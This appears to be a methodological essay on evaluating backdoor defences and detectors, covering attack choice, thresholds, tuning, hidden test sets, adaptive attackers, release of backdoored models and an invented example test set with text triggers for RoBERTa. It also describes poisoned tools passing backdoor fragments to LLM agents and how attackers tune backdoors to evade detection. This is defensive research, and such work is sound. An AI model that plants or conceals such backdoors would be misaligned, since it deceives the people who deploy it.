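Running a public benchmark unchanged means using the same files, settings and metric as everyone else. It also checks that the software works. Yan and colleagues first got good results on TrojAI's models, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain their detectors' later failures.

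### Which attacks, models and data to combine

If a researcher tests one attack only on a ResNet and another only on a vision transformer, she can't tell whether a difference in the results comes from the attack or the architecture. Testing both attacks on both architectures solves this. She also learns more from a few attacks of different kinds than from many similar ones.

Attacks for a test set can be chosen by where they leave traces. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measures the traces that ten attacks leave in the images, the model's internal representations and its parameters. BppAttack left the smallest traces in the images, Adap-Patch in the representations and Grond in the parameters. Attacks with smaller traces in the images tended to leave slightly larger ones in the parameters. A test set with BppAttack, Adap-Patch and Grond would therefore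 be more informative than one with three attacks that all use invisible triggers.

Some combinations of attack, dataset and model produce no working backdoor. On CIFAR-10, BppAttack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.8% in ResNet-18 but only 3.5% in ViT-Small, a small vision transformer. Researchers therefore have to report the ASR before the defence is applied for every combination.

Defences would be easier to compare if each were tested at more than one poisoning rate. ABL picks out the 500 training images that the model seems to learn fastest, then makes the model unlearn them. When Wu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against a clean-label attack called LC, none of the 500 images were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all of them were when it was 10%. Testing only one of these rates would make this stage of the method look like either a complete failure or a complete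 success.

### Thresholds and clean items

A researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the test results can pick the one that best separates those particular models. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* avoids this by comparing detectors at a fixed false positive rate on clean data.

One way to fix the threshold is to run the detector on some clean models outside the test set and take the highest score. If there are n of these calibration models and a new clean model comes from the same source, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance of a false alarm on the new model is therefore

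1 / (n + 1),

which is 5% with 19 calibration models and 1% with 99. This is an average over all the groups of calibration models she might have drawn, and the rate for her particular group can be higher or lower.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses ROC-AUC as its main measure, partly to avoid differences in how researchers tune thresholds. A paper on a detector should report both ROC-AUC and results at a fixed threshold.

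The test set also needs clean items. These should include matched controls when testing a detector, and models without a backdoor when testing a removal defence.

### Repeats, and what to report

Running a defence ten times on one backdoored model shows how much its results vary on that model, but not whether it would work on another model with the same kind of backdoor. To test that, researchers have to train the backdoored model again with new seeds.

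In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) tested 16 removal defences in 288 attack scenarios, giving the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. They repeated each test ten times with a new random selection of images, which shows how much a result depends on which images the defender has.

Dunnett and colleagues also report *recovery accuracy*, the share of triggered inputs that the repaired model classifies correctly. Suppose a backdoored model reads a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign, and the repaired model reads it as a yield sign. The ASR is zero because the attack has failed, but recovery accuracy is also zero because the model still misreads the sign.

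A paper should give the running time with and without the defence on the same hardware, and it should list runs that crashed or timed out. It should also give the result for every model instead of only averages.

### Which of the eleven recommendations rest on experiments

Abad and colleagues make eleven recommendations. Their own experiments support some of these much better than others.

| Recommendation | Basis |
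| --- | --- |
| R1: Publish source code | Judgement, though they could only re-run defences that had public code |
| R2: Study more defences that act before or during training | Judgement |
| R3: Vary datasets, model families and attacks instead of adding more of the same | Experiments: results changed with the dataset and architecture |
| R4: Combine general defences with specialised ones | Judgement |
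| R5: Use attacks that are stealthy in different ways | Partly experiments: the type of trigger mattered, but they did not measure stealth |
| R6: Report running time | Experiments: three defences did not finish on ImageNet-1K |
| R7: Report the effect on clean models | Experiments: several defences damaged models that had no backdoor |
| R8: Test easy attacks, hard attacks and attackers who know the defence | Partly experiments: they adapted no attack to a particular defence |
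| R9: Tune and validate on several datasets | Partly experiments: default settings transferred badly, but they did no tuning |
| R10: Repeat runs and report the spread | Experiments, in one setting |
| R11: Define standard protocols | Judgement, prompted by the cost of their study |

R2 and R4 concern which defences to develop, so following them would not make evaluations more comparable. The experimental part of R8 supports testing easy attacks. BadNets still had an average attack success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100 against a defence called Compatibility Clustering, so researchers cannot assume that a method built for difficult attacks will stop simple ones.

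Dunnett and colleagues also found that defences varied considerably between settings, which supports recommendation R3. The measurements by Tajalli and colleagues support R5, though three members of that team had also worked on the recommendations.

In an appendix, Abad and colleagues add that researchers who tune their own defence should put the same effort into tuning the defences they compare it with. They also propose a public list of baseline results that every paper would have to report. Neither the recommendations nor the appendix covers thresholds or matched controls, probably because most of the defences they re-ran were not whole-model detectors.

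### A template for describing a self-built test set

Tajalli and colleagues record each model's clean accuracy, attack success rate, dataset, architecture, poisoning rate, target class, random seed and attack settings. They also record which training examples they poisoned, so that others can trace a result back to the data.

It would also help to record the trigger strength used in training and in testing, because some attacks use a stronger trigger in testing. On CIFAR-10, Narcissus changes a pixel by at most 6% of the brightness range in the poisoned training images and 19% in the test images. Someone who rebuilt the attack with the weaker trigger throughout would probably get a lower attack success rate (ASR).

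A detector's test set also needs a description of its clean models, selection rules and threshold. The researcher with the film reviews might fill in the template as follows for ten backdoored and ten clean models. All the results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Job and access | Judging whole models, with access to the weights and 200 clean reviews |
| Attacker's access | Training data only |
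| Base data | 10,000 training sentences from SST-2 |
| Architecture | RoBERTa-base, starting from the public pretrained weights |
| Triggers | "brindle", "ochre", "by and large", "on a Tuesday" and "I watched this in spring", at the start of the review, the same in training and testing |
| Target behaviour | The label "positive" for negative reviews with the trigger |
| Poisoning rate | Each trigger once at 3% (300 sentences) and once at 0.5% (50 sentences) |
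| Training | Learning rate of 0.00002, five passes, no early stopping |
| Clean models | Ten matched controls with the same seeds and the original, unpoisoned sentences |
| Seeds | 1 to 12, one for each pair of models |
| Selection | ASR of at least 70% and clean accuracy of at least 90%; two of 12 pairs rejected, for ASRs of 31% and 58% |
| Range of ASR | 74% to 100% |
| Range of clean accuracy | 91.5% to 93.2% for backdoored models, 91.7% to 93.4% for controls |
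| Threshold | Highest score among 19 other clean models, with seeds 101 to 119 |
| Software and hardware | Exact library versions in the release; one A100 processor |
| Release | All 43 models, the positions of the poisoned sentences, the code and the detector's score for each model |

The entries also show that the set's ten backdoored models cover only five triggers, one dataset and one architecture. Each trigger appears at both poisoning rates, so easier triggers at one rate can't explain a difference between them. With only five models at each rate, though, she could detect only a large difference. She has also kept the two rejected pairs, so others can check whether the detector misses weak backdoors.

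If an attack can fail, evaluators also have to state which runs they count as compromised. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies attacks in which poisoned tools pass fragments of a backdoor to a team of AI agents. The test set has 2,082 runs, mostly from 100 tasks for each combination of five models, two sets of tools and two conditions, clean and attacked. The agents get the same instructions in both conditions. In many attacked runs the fragments never come together, so safe runs make up most of the test set. A detector's score would depend heavily on whether the evaluator labels these failed attacks as safe or compromised.

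### Default or tuned settings for rival methods

A good argument for using default settings, as Abad and colleagues do, is that a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate. An evaluator who tunes a defence until that rate is low is using information that the defence's users will not have.

The argument for tuning is that a default is often the setting that worked on the original paper's dataset. Wu and colleagues varied one setting of NAD, the weight it gives to imitating its teacher model. Too much weight severely reduced clean accuracy, and zero weight left the Blended backdoor in place. The settings they varied for ABL and I-BAU made little difference. Comparing the three defences at their defaults can therefore put NAD at a disadvantage while barely affecting the other two.

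Tuning matters for one of Dunnett and colleagues' main findings, that most newer removal defences do not clearly improve on Fine-Pruning and ordinary fine-tuning. For example, two methods designed to improve on a pruning defence called ANP did worse than ANP. Dunnett and colleagues used the default settings from BackdoorBench or the original papers, so some of the newer methods might have done better with tuning. But a user who relies on the defaults would get the results they measured.

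A sensible compromise is to report each defence's results both with its default settings and after tuning. Every defence gets the same number of tuning attempts, say 20, on models outside the test set. The researcher chooses between the attempts using only information that a defender would have, such as clean accuracy. The effort is still only roughly equal, because 20 attempts can cover one setting thoroughly but not six settings, which have 64 combinations even with two values each.

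### Hidden or open test data

Reese and colleagues prefer hidden test models, but hidden testing needs an organiser with money and staff. NIST ran submissions on a dedicated server, at first with six V100 GPUs. NIST had to protect government computers from code it did not fully trust, and a team debugging its program on the server had to wait for the next cycle, which started every ten minutes.

Open test sets require far fewer resources to use and let researchers see why a method failed on a particular model, but researchers can still tune their methods on the test models.

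TrojAI reduced the burden of hidden testing by accepting unofficial submissions, which ran on the same hidden models but did not have to pass all the software checks. A small laboratory can get part of the benefit of hidden testing without a server if a colleague who has not worked on the detector makes a few models and reveals which ones have backdoors only after the detector's verdicts are recorded. This prevents tuning on those models, although the colleague may build them the way the laboratory usually does.

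### One standard set or many diverse ones

Wu and colleagues argue that different settings lead to unfair comparisons and sometimes to false conclusions, so they propose one standard procedure. Tajalli and colleagues warn that attackers can game any fixed benchmark by optimising against its metrics. Developers can similarly tune a defence to a benchmark's particular backdoors until it finds them easily.

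Yan and colleagues add that an attacker may not choose a benchmark's usual settings. Benchmark makers tend to pick settings that produce a reliable backdoor quickly, but an attacker trains the model only once and can accept a slower method if it makes the backdoor harder to detect.

Abad and colleagues recommend both diversity (R3) and standard protocols (R11). These are compatible if every paper uses a small common core and adds its own test items. Dunnett and colleagues did this by taking most of their software from BackdoorBench and adding five defences that it lacked. The common core allows comparison with other papers, and the additions test whether the result holds elsewhere. The core still needs replacing from time to time, and older results then can't be compared with new ones unless somebody reruns the old defences.

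### Fixed attacks or attackers who know the defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) is a guide to testing defences against inputs that fool a model. It calls tests without adaptive attackers "of very limited utility", because existing attacks were designed to beat existing defences and may fail against a new one for accidental reasons.

This argument applies to backdoors too, except that an attacker has to plant a backdoor before the defender examines the model, whereas someone who fools a finished model can study the defence first. For example, an attacker who released a model in 2024 could not have prepared it for a detector from 2026. Once a defence is public, however, later attackers can prepare for it.

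Adaptive tests are also hard to compare between papers. Each defence needs its own attack, so a low ASR may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was poor. The person who invented the defence often designs the attack too, and has little reason to try hard.

Yan and colleagues' gentler and more forceful training is a useful compromise between fixed attacks and attacks tailored to each defence, because every detector faces the same changes and the results stay comparable. A paper could report results for fixed attacks, these standard variations and one attack designed against its own defence, but only the first two should go into a ranking. The third can show that the defence is breakable, but if that attack fails, the defence may still be insecure.

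### Releasing backdoored models or restricting them

Releasing backdoored models lets other researchers test a new defence on exactly the same backdoors. Tajalli and colleagues published their backdoored ResNet-18 models and the poisoned data for three of their four datasets. Releasing only code and seeds is less reliable, since training on a different processor or software version can produce different weights from the same seed.

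The case for restricting access to backdoored test models is that someone might use one without knowing it has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public model, inserts a backdoor and uploads the result under a similar name. With a released test model, the attacker would only have to remove the warning. Publishing can also help attackers avoid detection. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own findings, but published them because they believe that exposing weaknesses leads to better defences.

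The risk of releasing a backdoored model depends on the model. A network that misreads small photographs that contain a white square is of little use to anyone, so there is little reason to withhold it. A capable language model that answers harmful requests is more dangerous, and its makers could limit downloads to researchers who identify themselves. They would then have to process requests for years, because the comparison would end if the models became unavailable. In either case, the file name should identify the model as backdoored, because a separate description is easily lost.

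Storage is a practical obstacle as well. The 24 models in TrojAI's text-generation round take up 305 gigabytes.

### What a small laboratory can afford

Abad and colleagues' successful runs took 170 days and used about 78% of their computing credits. Preparation and errors used the rest, so a laboratory should plan for at least a quarter more time than its final runs need. Some ImageNet-1K runs also failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

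With a public list of baseline results for five older defences, a paper that would otherwise need 180 runs would need only 30, or less than two days of computing. But researchers would have to test the new defence on exactly the same models used for the list, and a mistake in the list would spread to every paper that used it.

Researchers can also save time by testing only some combinations. Three attacks, three architectures and three datasets make 27 combinations, but this arrangement, called a Latin square, needs only nine:

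| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | BadNets | BppAttack | Grond |
| VGG-16 | Grond | BadNets | BppAttack |
| ViT-Small | BppAttack | Grond | BadNets |

Each attack is tested once with every architecture and once with every dataset, so the averages for the three attacks are comparable, but only if no combination behaves unusually. BppAttack hardly works in ViT-Small on CIFAR-10, so every defence would seem to succeed there. That result would distort the averages for BppAttack, ViT-Small and CIFAR-10.

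With fewer options, a small laboratory can test every combination. For a removal defence, a reasonable minimum would be:

- 12 backdoored models from BackdoorBench's ready-made files, covering three attacks, two architectures and two datasets
- four clean models, one for each architecture and dataset
- four models with backdoors that the laboratory designs to survive its own defence
- two older defences for comparison, Fine-Pruning and ordinary fine-tuning
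- three runs of each defence on each model, with different clean images.

The 20 × 3 × 3 = 180 runs would take about 11 days on one processor at Abad and colleagues' average speed, or two weeks with the extra quarter. To test a detector, the laboratory could use the 20 film-review models, the 19 calibration models and the 140 TrojAI sentiment classifiers on which Yan and colleagues tested their detectors. It should also run one older detector and one trivial baseline on all the test models.

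Either package would show whether a defence ruins clean models, works on only one architecture or does no better than a simple older method, but neither could rank two good defences that differ by a few percentage points. If the detector flagged none of the ten clean film-review models, its false positive rate on such models could still be as high as 26%. All three runs of a removal defence use the same backdoored model, so they don't show how the defence would do if someone planted that backdoor again. The packages also provide no evidence about much larger models, and four backdoors designed by the defence's own inventors are a weaker test than a determined attacker would provide.
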